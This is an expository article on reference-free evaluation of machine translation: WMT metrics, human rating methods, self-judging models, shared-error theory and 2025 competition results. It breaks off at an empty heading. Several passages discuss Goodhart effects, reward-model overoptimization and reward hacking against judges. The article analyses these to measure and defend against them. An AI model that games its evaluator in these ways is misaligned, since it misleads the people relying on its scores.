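# How far a model's judgment of its own outputs can be trusted without outside references

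## Judging a translation without a reference

People usually judge a machine translation by comparing it with a reference, which is a trusted translation of the same text, typically by a professional. References are slow and expensive to produce, and most of the text people translate day to day doesn't have one. Quality estimation (QE) instead scores a translation using only the source text and the translation itself.

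A judge is any model or metric that assigns a number to the quality of an output, and the generator is the model that produced the output. The two can be unrelated programs, but large language models now often do both jobs, and sometimes one model grades its own translation. Translation is a good field for testing how far such grades can be trusted, because it has years of human ratings to check them against. WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, has evaluated translation systems since 2006 and has tested automatic judges against human ratings since 2007 (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024, *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*).

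### One sentence, three translations

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its competition for judges with the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano." A good translation is "We don't speak Italian." The paper's bad example, "I don't speak Spanish!", is faultless English but gets both the speaker and the language wrong. Suppose there is also a third candidate, "Italian is by us not spoken," which is unnatural English but has the right meaning.

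If the good translation is the reference, a reference-based metric can score the other two. BLEU, for example, counts the runs of words that an output shares with the reference. The Spanish sentence shares two of its four words, "don't speak", in the right order, while the clumsy sentence shares one of its six. Counting shared words therefore ranks the wrong translation above the clumsy but correct one. Newer metrics compare numerical representations of meaning instead of spellings. This should help the clumsy sentence, since "spoken" is close to "speak", but "Spanish" is also fairly close to "Italian", which could help the wrong translation too. Every reference-based metric also depends on the choices of whoever wrote the reference. The Italian verb form can also mean "let's not speak", so in some conversations "Let's not speak Italian" is the better translation, but it would score lower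 against a reference that uses the other reading.

A QE judge gets the Italian sentence and one candidate translation. If it handles Italian well, it should catch the error "Spanish", and it can't mark the clumsy version down for differing from a reference. But the score now depends entirely on the judge's own knowledge. If the source were in a language the judge handles poorly, it would mainly be scoring how good the English sounds, and the translation with "Spanish" would win again.

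To probe for this problem, the 2025 organisers ran SENTINEL-CAND, a judge that scores the output text with neither source nor reference and so cannot assess whether a translation is accurate. If such a judge does well, the test is too easy or rewards the wrong thing. SENTINEL-CAND finished in the lower half of the table, as the organisers had hoped, but still above COMETKiwi, a well-known QE judge from 2022 that uses the source. In separate test sets built to expose weaknesses, current judges also still gave good scores to fluent text that had little to do with the source.

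### The human yardstick

To say that a judge is wrong, someone has to establish the right score. WMT does this by asking people, mainly in two ways.

In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a professional translator marks each error in the output with a category and a severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) set the weights that became standard, with 1 point off for a minor error and 5 for a major one. The team tried major weights from 1 to 10, and 5 gave the best balance between ranking systems stably and telling them apart. A minor punctuation error loses only 0.1 points, a passage too garbled to annotate loses 25, and raters mark at most the five worst errors in a passage. On this scale "We don't speak Italian" loses nothing, and the clumsy sentence loses perhaps 1 point for style. "I don't speak Spanish!"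 loses 5 for naming the wrong language, probably 5 more for "I" in place of "we", and 0.1 if the rater counts the exclamation mark as an error.

MQM needs trained experts, and its deductions grow with the length of the text. A passage with two major errors scores −10. If the passage and its translation are repeated, the score becomes −20, although the quality has not changed. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed a cheaper method in *Error Span Annotation* (ESA). The rater marks errors as minor or major without categorizing them, then scores the whole passage from 0 to 100 with the marked errors in view. The 2025 guidelines describe 0 as "broken", 33 as "flawed", 66 as "good" and 100 as "perfect". In the illustration by Lavie and colleagues, the Spanish sentence gets 25. The clumsy one would presumably score around "good", but a rater who cares a lot about style could score it much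 lower.

Raters can differ widely in how many errors they mark. Kocmi and colleagues compared two MQM campaigns on the same English–German translations, both with experienced annotators. One group marked an average of 0.53 errors per passage and the other 3.37. Kocmi and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences between the two groups of annotators. Some of it comes from strictness, since people disagree about when an odd phrase counts as an error.

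Human raters overlook some errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators review finished annotations. Raters who reviewed their own marks left more than 80 percent of them unchanged, but they also added new errors equal to 30 percent of the original number for Chinese–English and 41 percent for English–German. When they reviewed a colleague's marks, they deleted between a fifth and a quarter of them and added new ones equal to more than half the original number. The researchers also planted fake errors among the marks. Most raters deleted most of these, but one kept 79 percent.

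In the same data, two independent raters agreed only 53 to 58 percent of the time on whether one translation of a passage was better than, worse than or equal to another. So a judge that agrees with one rater about that often may be doing as well as a second rater. Reviewing the marks raised agreement, which suggests that some of the disagreement is noise that more careful work can remove.

### Segment level and system level

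A segment is the passage that a rater scores as one unit, which was a sentence in WMT data up to 2024 and has been about a paragraph since. Segment-level evaluation tests whether a judge orders different translations of one passage as a human would. This is the relevant test for someone deciding whether a particular letter can go out unchecked. System-level evaluation tests whether the judge's scores, averaged over a test set, rank translation systems correctly, which is what a developer needs to know when choosing which of two systems to release.

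For systems, WMT uses soft pairwise accuracy, which Thompson and colleagues devised. Take two systems, A and B, and suppose A has the higher average. To see how easily luck could produce such a lead, go through the passages, swap the two systems' scores at random or leave them in place, and recompute the lead. Do this many times. The share of shuffles in which A leads by at least as much as it really did is a p-value. Near 0 it means that A is clearly better, near 1 that A is clearly worse, and around 0.5 that the two are indistinguishable. Compute it once from the human scores and once from the judge's, and the judge's credit for that pair of systems is

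1 − |p(human) − p(judge)|.

Soft pairwise accuracy is the average credit a judge earns over all pairs of systems. The judge loses credit for picking the wrong winner, and also for being confident when the human scores don't clearly favor either system.

Ties make it hard to evaluate a judge on individual passages. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) found that human scores tied in up to 53 percent of the pairs in WMT's 2022 data, mostly because neither translation had any errors. A judge that outputs long decimals almost never gives two translations exactly the same score, so it would miss nearly all of these ties. They propose tie-calibrated pairwise accuracy, which compares only translations of the same passage and counts a pair as correct if the judge and the humans pick the same winner or both have a tie. Two judge scores count as tied when they differ by less than a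 threshold. The threshold is the one that gives the judge its best result on the test set.

That last step, finding the threshold, requires human scores. It is fair to every judge in a competition, but a user with no human ratings can't do it. Deutsch and colleagues also found that the best threshold for Chinese–English changed so much between 2021 and 2022 that neither year's value worked well on the other. A user therefore can't tell from the judge's scores alone how large a difference between them has to be to mean anything.

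The two levels can come apart completely. Here are invented scores out of 100 for two systems on four passages:

| Passage | Human, A | Human, B | Judge, A | Judge, B | Same winner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 75 | no |
| 2 | 85 | 70 | 65 | 70 | no |
| 3 | 85 | 65 | 95 | 60 | yes |
| 4 | 60 | 65 | 90 | 75 | no |
| Average | 80 | 70 | 80 | 70 | yes |

The judge's averages match the human averages exactly. With four passages, there are 16 ways to swap the scores. A's lead is at least as large as the observed one in two of them for the human scores (p = 0.125) and in four for the judge's scores (p = 0.25). Soft pairwise accuracy is one minus the difference between these p-values, or 1 − 0.125 = 0.875, which looks excellent. But segment-level accuracy is one in four, and no tie threshold improves it because the humans never scored a tie.

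Averaging works here because the judge's errors on single passages happen to cancel, which they do only if they don't favor one system. If the judge consistently scored A too high, perhaps because A and the judge are the same model (self-preference, the tendency of a judge to overrate its own outputs), averaging would not remove the bias, and a larger test set would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

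Human raters also agree more on how systems rank than on how individual passages score. The two MQM groups that marked very different numbers of errors still ordered 94.9 percent of the 78 system pairs the same way, but their scores for individual passages had a rank correlation below 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

### From round trips to quality estimation

People wanted reference-free scores well before language models could supply them. The popular method was round-trip translation, in which a user translates a text into a language they cannot read, translates the result back with the same system, and compares it with the original. This is self-assessment in a strict sense, because one system both produces the translation and checks it.

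Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, gave three reasons to distrust the method. The return translation may be what garbled the result. Even two good human translators would not reproduce the original wording. And a clean result can hide a bad translation, which matters most for self-assessment. Babelfish, a free web translator of the time, turned "tit for tat" into the meaningless Portuguese "melharuco para o tat", then back into a perfect "tit for tat". Somers explains that systems of that period substituted word for word when they could not analyse a sentence, and that substituting in the other direction recovers much the same words. A failure in the first translation could therefore make the test easier to pass.

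Somers then measured the correlation between the BLEU scores of outward and round-trip translations, using five free systems and four texts of about 100 sentences each. It was −0.04, which is close to zero. A second word-overlap measure gave 0.61, which he still thought far too low for choosing a system. He added that both measures were automatic and that human raters might reach different results. Later work with human raters did find round-trip translation somewhat informative for longer texts, but not for individual sentences.

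Meanwhile, researchers had borrowed confidence estimation from speech recognition, giving each output a number for how likely it was to be right. Participants in a 2003 summer workshop at Johns Hopkins University trained classifiers for this on signals that included the translation system's own probabilities. They had few human judgments to learn from, so they mostly used automatic metric scores instead. Around 2009, Lucia Specia and colleagues recast the problem as predicting the quality score a human would give each sentence, and it became known as quality estimation (QE). WMT added a QE competition in 2012, alongside its older one for reference-based metrics.

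The two competitions ran side by side until 2025, when WMT (2025) merged them into one, with references as an optional input. Two of that year's 16 language pairs, English into Italian and English into Maasai, had no references. *Pterodactyl* (Y., 2026), which describes a low-cost judge for sorting translations, notes that reference-free judges built on language models have gained ground in recent rounds. One of the 2026 tasks required this kind of sorting, with judges picking out error-free passages that could go to readers without a human check.

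In 2025, professional translators wrote WMT's references from scratch. For 2026, WMT (2026) announced references made by editing machine output or by automatic generation and selection. Such a reference is likely to keep some of the machine's choices, so a score that uses it is less independent of machine translation than a score that uses a reference written from scratch.

### How close the judge stands to the generator

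"Reference-free" covers very different arrangements, and how far a judgment can be trusted depends largely on how closely the judge is related to the generator. There are four degrees of closeness.

A model's own probabilities are the closest possible judge of its translations. A language model writes a translation a fragment at a time and assigns a probability to each fragment, so generating the translation also produces a confidence score. UvA-MT, a 2025 WMT entry, relies entirely on these probabilities. Its builders tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, so that its probabilities would follow quality, and used the average probability of a translation as the score. They used no human ratings. They also entered the same model in the translation competition, so it was one of the systems it graded.

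The model that wrote a translation can also be prompted to score it, using a fresh prompt that contains the source and the finished translation. This differs from reading off probabilities because the model now processes the translation as a text to assess and may detect an error it made while writing. The 2025 organisers prompted twelve general-purpose models to score translations this way, without examples or special training. Any model used like this is grading itself whenever the translation is its own.

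Two models are related if one is a larger or later version of the other, or was trained on the other's outputs. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues (2026) prompted Gemma 3 27B to grade translations. If that model graded UvA-MT's output, the generator and judge would belong to the same family and might well share any gaps the family has in Italian.

A separately built judge trained on human ratings is the most independent of the generator. COMETKiwi, the standard example, is a pretrained multilingual model further trained to predict the scores that people gave to past translations. But a separately trained judge can still share a base model with the generator. MetricX-25, another judge of this kind, and the translation system UvA-MT both start from Gemma 3 12B.

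A trained QE judge needs no reference when someone uses it, but it has already learned from human ratings. COMETKiwi was trained on ratings that WMT collected between 2017 and 2019 and on another rated corpus, and MetricX-25 on ratings from 2015 to 2023. For the 2026 competition, WMT (2026) pointed entrants to human judgments going back to 2008. Good performance by such a judge is therefore weak evidence that a model can check itself unaided, because the judge was trained on thousands of human ratings. Its training also covers only what people have rated, and some of the 2026 language pairs have no earlier ratings. A general-purpose model with a grading prompt skips this training, but some of WMT's ratings may well have been in the text it learned from, since they have been public for years.

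## What theory says about a judge with no outside check

The closer a judge stands to the generator, the more likely the two are to make the same mistakes. A simple model of a score shows what that costs. Write the judge's score for a translation as

score = quality + shared error + noise

Quality is the score that careful human raters would settle on. Shared error is the part of the judge's mistake that the generator also makes. For example, if both models think "tit for tat" is about a bird, the generator writes about a bird and the judge approves. Noise is whatever changes from one scoring to the next, such as the randomness when a prompted model samples its answer. We assume for now that the three parts vary independently, and we choose units in which quality has a variance of 1.

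The variances of independent quantities add up, so the score's variance is 1 plus the variances of the two errors. Its covariance with quality is just 1, because neither error varies with quality. A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which gives

correlation with quality = 1 / √(1 + shared variance + noise variance)

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use the same formula with a single error term.

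Suppose quality, the shared error and the noise each have a variance of 1. One score then correlates with quality at 1/√3, or 0.58. Asking the judge k times and averaging the scores divides the noise variance by k. Four repeats raise the correlation to 0.67 and ten raise it to 0.69, but it can't exceed 1/√2, or 0.71, because averaging doesn't reduce the shared error. Repetition doesn't help with a trained judge like COMETKiwi, which returns the same score every time.

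Adding different judges helps only as far as their errors differ. If each judge's error has variance σ² and any two errors correlate at ρ, the average of k judges has an error variance of

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

which never drops below ρσ², however large the panel. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) works through a panel of twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9. They remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would, while their random noise shrinks to 0.29 of a single member's. So the panel's scores look much steadier and are almost as biased as before. Real panels can come uncomfortably close to this, judging by the title result of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026).

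Assuming that a judge's errors are independent of quality probably overstates the accuracy of a judge related to the generator. When the two share a blind spot, the generator makes errors that the judge fails to penalize, which inflates scores where quality is low. Shared error and quality are then negatively correlated. With a covariance of −0.5 between them and the same variances as before, the correlation of a single score with quality falls from 0.58 to 0.35. If the judge instead mostly overrates translations that are already good, the covariance is positive, and a value of +0.5 raises the correlation to 0.75.

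### Why agreement does not reveal accuracy

These calculations need the variance of the shared error, which a user can't get from the scores. The user can observe how well a judge's repeated scores correlate with each other. In the model, this correlation is (1 + shared variance) / (1 + shared variance + noise variance), or 0.67 in the example. But a judge with no shared error and a noise variance of 0.5 has the same repeat correlation, and its scores correlate with quality at 0.82. So does a judge with a shared variance of 8 and a noise variance of 4.5, whose scores correlate with quality at only 0.27. A judge's consistency therefore sets a maximum for its accuracy (here 0.82) but no minimum.

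The scores contain only the sum of quality and shared error, so moving any amount from one to the other leaves every score unchanged. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) derives the same limit for panels of judges: without further assumptions or an external anchor, neither the judges' scores nor their disagreement can identify an error that all of them share. An external anchor is evidence of quality that does not come from the generator or a judge related to it, such as human ratings.

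With yes-or-no verdicts, too, the rate at which two judges agree does not determine how accurate they are. Suppose two judges decide whether each translation is acceptable, and their errors are independent. If each is right 90 percent of the time, both are right on 81 percent of translations and both are wrong on 1 percent, so they agree on 82 percent. If each is right only 10 percent of the time, both are right on 1 percent and both are wrong on 81 percent, so they still agree on 82 percent. A perfect judge and one that is right 82 percent of the time would also agree on 82 percent. Two judges with identical errors agree on every translation, whatever their accuracy.

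More agreement can even mean more undetected error. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate at which two judges both accept a false claim. If they wrongly accept shares p and q of the false claims, and their errors correlate at ρ, the rate is

pq + ρ × √(p(1 − p)) × √(q(1 − q))

Suppose two judges each wrongly accept 10 percent of bad translations. If their errors are independent, 1 percent of bad translations get past both. That share rises to 5.5 percent if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 10 percent if they are identical. The judges' agreement on bad translations also rises, from 82 percent to 91 and then 100. Someone who took agreement as a sign of reliability would therefore prefer the judges with identical errors, even though the second catches none of the first one's mistakes.

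Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, points out that two experts who disagree can't both be perfect, whereas complete agreement rules out nothing. In one of his examples, two graders each sorted 25 comparisons into "A is better", "B is better" and "tie". One called 10 of them ties and the other only 3. Using only the number of times each grader chose each label, he shows that at least one grader was at most 46 percent accurate on at least one label, but these totals aren't enough to tell which grader it was.

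Contradictions help in a similar way. A judge that accepts both "We don't speak Italian" and "We speak Italian" as translations of one sentence must be wrong about at least one. Gorbett and colleagues count the pairs of opposite claims in which two models accept both sides, which gives a guaranteed minimum for their shared errors without any labels. In their illustration, two models judge 100 pairs of opposite claims and both accept the false claim in 10. In 6 of these they also accept the true claim, so the contradiction reveals the shared error. In the other 4 they reject the true claim, which looks the same as a correct judgment without labels. Two judges that never contradict themselves could therefore still share many errors.

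Accuracy can be recovered if the user assumes more. The best-known assumption is that at least three judges make independent errors. Let x be twice a judge's accuracy minus 1. Under this assumption, the product of any two judges' x values equals twice their agreement rate minus 1. Three judges therefore give three equations in three unknowns, and *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2021) uses a third judge in this way. If every pair agrees 82 percent of the time, x is either 0.8 for every judge or −0.8 for every judge, so they are all right 90 percent of the time or all right 10 percent of the time. If the user also assumes that most judges beat chance, the answer is 90 percent.

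Other assumptions can do part of the work:

- Real judges may wrongly accept and wrongly reject at different rates. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) recovers both rates if the user knows what share of the items belongs to each class, here the share of acceptable translations.
- Two judges are enough if they grade two collections of text with different shares of acceptable translations, and each judge's error rates stay the same in both. Slote and Lee (2024), in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, apply this method, known as Hui-Walter. One collection yields three independent counts for five unknowns, while two collections yield six counts for six unknowns.
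- Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, add logical constraints between tasks, such as classes that exclude each other, so that some combinations of answers must contain an error.

Independence is the assumption least likely to hold when the judges are related models. If three judges are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors correlate at 0.57, each pair agrees 82 percent of the time, and the three-judge method would estimate their accuracy at 90 percent. Errors in repeated votes from a single model can correlate even more strongly, at 0.66 to 0.97 in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026). Some newer methods drop independence and model the common causes of error instead. *CARE* (2026), for example, allows for hidden factors, such as length or formality, that sway all the judges at once. But this requires a different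 assumption about how the judges' errors are structured, and the verdicts alone can't fully test that either.

### What selection does to quality

People often use a judge to choose outputs as well as to measure their quality. In reranking, the generator writes n candidate translations and the system keeps the one the judge scores highest. We then need to know how much this selection improves the translation.

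Assume that score and quality are jointly normal, which means that both follow bell curves and that average quality rises in a straight line with the score. Measure each in its own standard deviations. The slope of the line is then the correlation r, so candidates that score s above average have, on average, a quality of r × s above average. Let E(n) be the expected value of the largest of n random draws from a standard bell curve. The winner's score will on average be E(n) above the mean, and its quality r × E(n) above the mean. With a correlation of 0.5:

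| Candidates | Gain in score | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

The winner is better, and adding more candidates improves it further. But its score rises by twice the real improvement, so the gap between the measured and real gains widens as candidates are added.

Having the same judge score the winner again removes the noise but not the shared error. For the earlier judge, whose two errors each had a variance of 1, the best of 20 candidates beats the average score by 1.87 × √3, or 3.23 units. Quality, shared error and noise each contribute a third of that, or 1.08. When the judge rescores the winner, the new noise averages zero and the lead shrinks to 2.16. Half of that is shared error, so the second score still overstates the winner's quality, and a related judge with the same shared error would confirm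 it. This is one form of metric interference, the problem of using the same or a related judge both to shape outputs and to evaluate them.

The relevant correlation is between the judge's scores and human ratings across candidates for the same passage. A judge's scores can correlate well with human ratings over a whole test set because the judge distinguishes easy passages from hard ones, even if it is poor at choosing among 20 translations of one sentence.

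### When quality lags the score and when it falls

In the table, quality lags but never falls. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is more pessimistic. It is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can produce this effect.

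The lag in the table is what they call regressional Goodhart. Selecting for a high score also selects for error that happens to raise the score, so the winner's quality is predictably lower than its score suggests. They regard this as unavoidable with any imperfect measure. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this is ordinary selection error and misses the point of Goodhart's law, which is about things going unexpectedly wrong. An ordinary lag gives users of reranking a reason to distrust the size of the reported gain, but not to stop selecting.

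Extremal Goodhart is more serious. The relation between score and quality holds over the usual range but breaks down at extreme scores. A QE judge learns from ratings of ordinary translations, so a search through thousands of candidates may turn up kinds of text that no one rated. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length: informative answers tend to be long, so a judge may come to reward length, and optimizing against that judge produces longer answers that are no better. In translation, fluency could play this role. Strong systems tend to be both fluent and accurate, but polishing the English of a mistranslation doesn't make it more accurate. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent exploits the measure for its own goals. *Scaling Laws* set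 this case aside, saying the models it tested were too weak for such strategies, and warned that its results might not carry over to stronger ones.

It also matters whether the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose we take a judge with a correlation of 0.5, as in the table, and add a fault that gives one candidate in 1,000 a bonus of ten standard deviations, regardless of its quality. The fault barely shows up in a correlation study, where it lowers the correlation from 0.50 to 0.48. With 20 candidates, it lowers the expected gain in quality only from 0.93 to 0.91. With 100 candidates, the faulty judge's expected gain is 1.14. With 1,000, the expected gain falls to 0.68, less than with 20, because more likely than not at least one candidate gets the bonus, and whenever that happens a candidate with the bonus wins.

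*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general results about expected quality as selection becomes ever stricter, assuming errors are independent of quality. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the expected quality of the selected outputs returns to the average, as if there had been no selection. Intuitively, when enormous errors are more common than enormously good outputs, an enormous score is nearly always due to error. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit.

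El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that when quality has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution, stricter selection first raises true quality and then lowers it. They derive a rough rule for where the decline starts. If the correlation between scores and true quality is 0.9, it is unwise to keep less than about the top half, and if it is 0.99, less than the top 14 percent. By this rule, keeping the best of 20, or the top 5 percent, would require a correlation of almost 0.999. No translation judge comes near that for single passages, so if translation judges had errors of this kind, ordinary reranking would already be doing harm.

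There is some evidence that judges' errors are light-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are judges trained to predict human preferences between chatbot answers. They tested one of them on text written by a language model, and its scores looked roughly normal. They take this to suggest light-tailed errors, but it doesn't prove it, and neither model was a translation judge. Many translation judges also use a bounded scale, which rules out unlimited errors. A bad translation can still get the top score, though, and with enough candidates the top of the scale may fill up with translations the judge can't tell apart.

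Selecting outputs by score gives worse results if the judge's largest errors fall on the worst outputs. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the judge's error averages zero at every level of quality but has heavier tails where quality is lower. Stricter selection then drives expected quality down without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give another example, in which large overestimates go with low quality and selection pushes quality toward its minimum. They also show that selection can still work when the judge's error depends on quality. If the two are jointly normal and quality varies more than the error, stricter selection keeps raising quality, whatever their correlation. These examples are constructed, so they give little evidence of how often such failures occur. But the judges in the 2025 WMT competition that gave good scores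 to fluent text unrelated to the source made the same kind of mistake, greatly overestimating very bad translations.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

So far we have taken the judge's errors as given. The best argument for self-judgment is that the judge's errors should often be smaller than the generator's, because checking an answer can be easier than producing one. A Sudoku may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. A Portuguese speaker can tell that "melharuco para o tat" is nonsense even if they can't think of the right idiom. If models also find checking easier, a model could improve its own work without outside help.

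Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a quantity, the generation-verification gap. Let the generator produce many outputs, and let the judge's score determine how much weight each one receives. In the simplest version, outputs above a threshold count fully and the rest not at all. The gap is

average quality after weighting − average quality before

Suppose a generator is right 60 percent of the time, and the judge accepts 90 percent of its right answers and 30 percent of its wrong ones. Then 82 percent of the accepted answers are right, which is a gap of 22 points over the generator's 60 percent. If the judge accepts 90 percent of both right and wrong answers, the gap is zero, however confident its verdicts are. For a single prompt, the gap equals the covariance between the weight the judge gives each answer and the answer's quality, divided by the average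 weight. Song and colleagues note that the gap is positive whenever weight and quality are positively correlated.

A positive gap is therefore fairly easy to achieve. The judge with a correlation of 0.5 does so with a gain of 0.93 standard deviations from 20 candidates, even though its scores overstate the improvement by a factor of two. A positive gap shows that a model's judgment is of some use, which is much weaker than showing that it can be trusted as a measurement. Computing the gap also requires the true quality of the outputs, so establishing that a model has a positive gap takes outside evidence.

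Song and colleagues measured the gap for several families of models on tasks with known answers. On trivia questions it was close to zero. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, answered 41 percent correctly, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts changed this by less than a third of a percentage point. They had expected this, reasoning that a model either learned the fact or didn't. On four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, the same model solved 9 percent and filtering added 17 percentage points, but the three smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing. So a task that is easy to check in principle can still be too hard for a particular model to check. With the judge held fixed, the gap shrank as the generator became more capable, because its remaining errors were harder to detect.

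Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a more hopeful result for factual knowledge. They trained eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and tested them throughout training. The models consistently learned to recognize a correct answer before they could produce it. Frontier models showed the same pattern with real facts. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right final score 50 percent of the time, but accepted the right score 80 percent of the time and rejected a wrong one 88 percent of the time.

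The two results conflict less than they seem to. Some of the difference may come from the models, since Song and colleagues used base models from 2024 and earlier, but the source of the wrong answers probably matters more. Davidson and colleagues mostly asked models about wrong answers supplied from outside, and they define judging a model's own wrong answers as a separate case. A model often gives a wrong answer because it assigned that answer a high probability, which also makes it more likely to accept the answer on review. Davidson and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence that a model can check someone else's work than that it can check its own.

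Both teams ran their main experiments on other tasks, so whether translation has a gap must be judged partly by reasoning. Davidson and colleagues distinguish factual gaps, computational gaps (as with Sudoku) and aesthetic gaps, where a model recognizes good writing that it could not produce. Translation has something of all three. A second look can catch a dropped sentence or a wrong number, since the model could have got it right. Unnatural phrasing is also plausibly easier to notice than to avoid. A misunderstanding of the source is harder to catch, because there is no short test of whether an Italian sentence means what its English version says, apart from understanding the Italian, which the generator already failed to do.

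If this is right, the gap should depend on the direction of translation. A model that is strong in English and weak in Maasai may recognize bad Maasai better than it writes good Maasai, so it could usefully judge its own translations from English. When it translates from Maasai, its main weakness is in reading the source, and it has to read the same source again to judge the result. Comparing candidates with each other would not solve this. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines the gap using a verifier that picks one answer from several, with majority vote as an example. Translations rarely match word for word, so the nearest equivalent is MBR decoding, which picks the candidate most similar to the others. That should filter out occasional errors, but if the model misreads the source in most of its attempts, MBR decoding will favor a translation with that misreading.

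## How closely reference-free scores match human ratings

WMT presented its latest comparison of judges with human ratings in October 2026. According to the conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, the title of the findings includes the result "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". That is a change from 2025, when five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranked translation systems far less accurately than the best large models did. The two years are not directly comparable because WMT now shows raters three translations side by side, and its planned 2026 baselines include newer models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

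The 2025 competition tested 48 judges, some trained and some prompted, with and without references. Its results show in some detail where reference-free scores match human ratings.

### How a judge arrives at a score

COMETKiwi reads the source and the translation together. Its pretrained model, InfoXLM, turns the pair into a list of numbers, and a final layer converts the list into one score. In training, the developers adjusted the network until its scores came close to human ratings.

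MetricX-25 is larger and newer. Google converted Gemma 3 12B from a model that generates text into one that outputs a score, then trained it in two stages. The first stage used direct assessments, which are ratings from 0 to 100 by people who didn't mark errors, adjusted for how strict or lenient each rater was. The second mixed unadjusted direct assessments with MQM scores, all on a scale from 0 to 25. Each example was labeled with its type of rating, so the trained model can predict either type. Google entered one version that uses references, MetricX-25-Ref, and one that doesn't, MetricX-25-QE.

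A prompted judge does not receive this training. The 2025 organisers gave GPT-4.1 the source, the translation and instructions modelled on ESA, and used the number it returned as the score. GEMBA-v2, Microsoft's entry, uses the smaller GPT-4.1 mini to score every passage ten times and combines the results to reduce noise.

Other prompted judges list errors and compute the score from the list. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) describes one that prompts GPT-4.1 mini three times. The accuracy prompt contains the source and the translation. The fluency prompt contains only the translation, so that errors of meaning don't affect the model's judgment of the language. The third prompt contains the whole translated document and asks whether names and terms stay consistent. The model gives each error a severity from 1 to 4, and the score is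 minus the sum of the severities. For "I don't speak Spanish!" the model should mark "Spanish" and "I" as accuracy errors, and severities of 4 and 3 would give a score of −7. "Italian is by us not spoken" might lose only 2 points, for fluency.

### The split result of 2025

The organisers deliberately made the 2025 test hard by using an automatic difficulty estimator to pick source texts. The texts were passages of about a paragraph from news, short stories, social media and video transcripts. Around 20 systems translated them in each of 16 language pairs. People then rated the half of the passages on which the translations differed most.

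The table gives the average agreement with human ratings that Lavie and colleagues report over the 14 pairs that had references. The system-level figure is soft pairwise accuracy and the segment-level figure is tie-calibrated pairwise accuracy. Among the judges not introduced earlier, YiSi-1 compares numerical representations of the words in the translation and the reference, and chrF counts the runs of characters they share. TASER prompts o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. COMET-22 is a relative of COMETKiwi that also uses a reference. SENTINEL-SRC is a companion probe to SENTINEL-CAND that is given only the source instead of only the translation.

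| Judge | Reference? | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER-No-Ref | no | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| Claude 4 | no | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 | no | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| MetricX-25-Ref | yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25-QE | no | 0.681 | 0.524 |
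| SENTINEL-CAND | no | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| COMETKiwi | no | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| SENTINEL-SRC | no | 0.509 | 0.193 |

SENTINEL-SRC provides a baseline for these numbers because it can't distinguish one translation of a passage from another. It gives every system the same average, so its system-level score of 0.509 is roughly what a judge would get with no information about which system is better. COMETKiwi scores barely higher, and UvA-MT's score from its own probabilities is lower, at 0.466. At segment level, SENTINEL-SRC scores every pair as a tie, so its 0.193 should be about the share of pairs that the human raters tied. A judge that returned random decimals would get half of the pairs they didn't tie right, for a score of about 0.40.

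On this scale, the best prompted models rank systems very well. GPT-4.1 ranks them better than YiSi-1, even though YiSi-1 uses a reference and GPT-4.1 does not. On single passages, however, YiSi-1 leads with 0.558, GPT-4.1 scores well below it, and Claude 4 does worse than random decimals would.

### How poor single scores can make good averages

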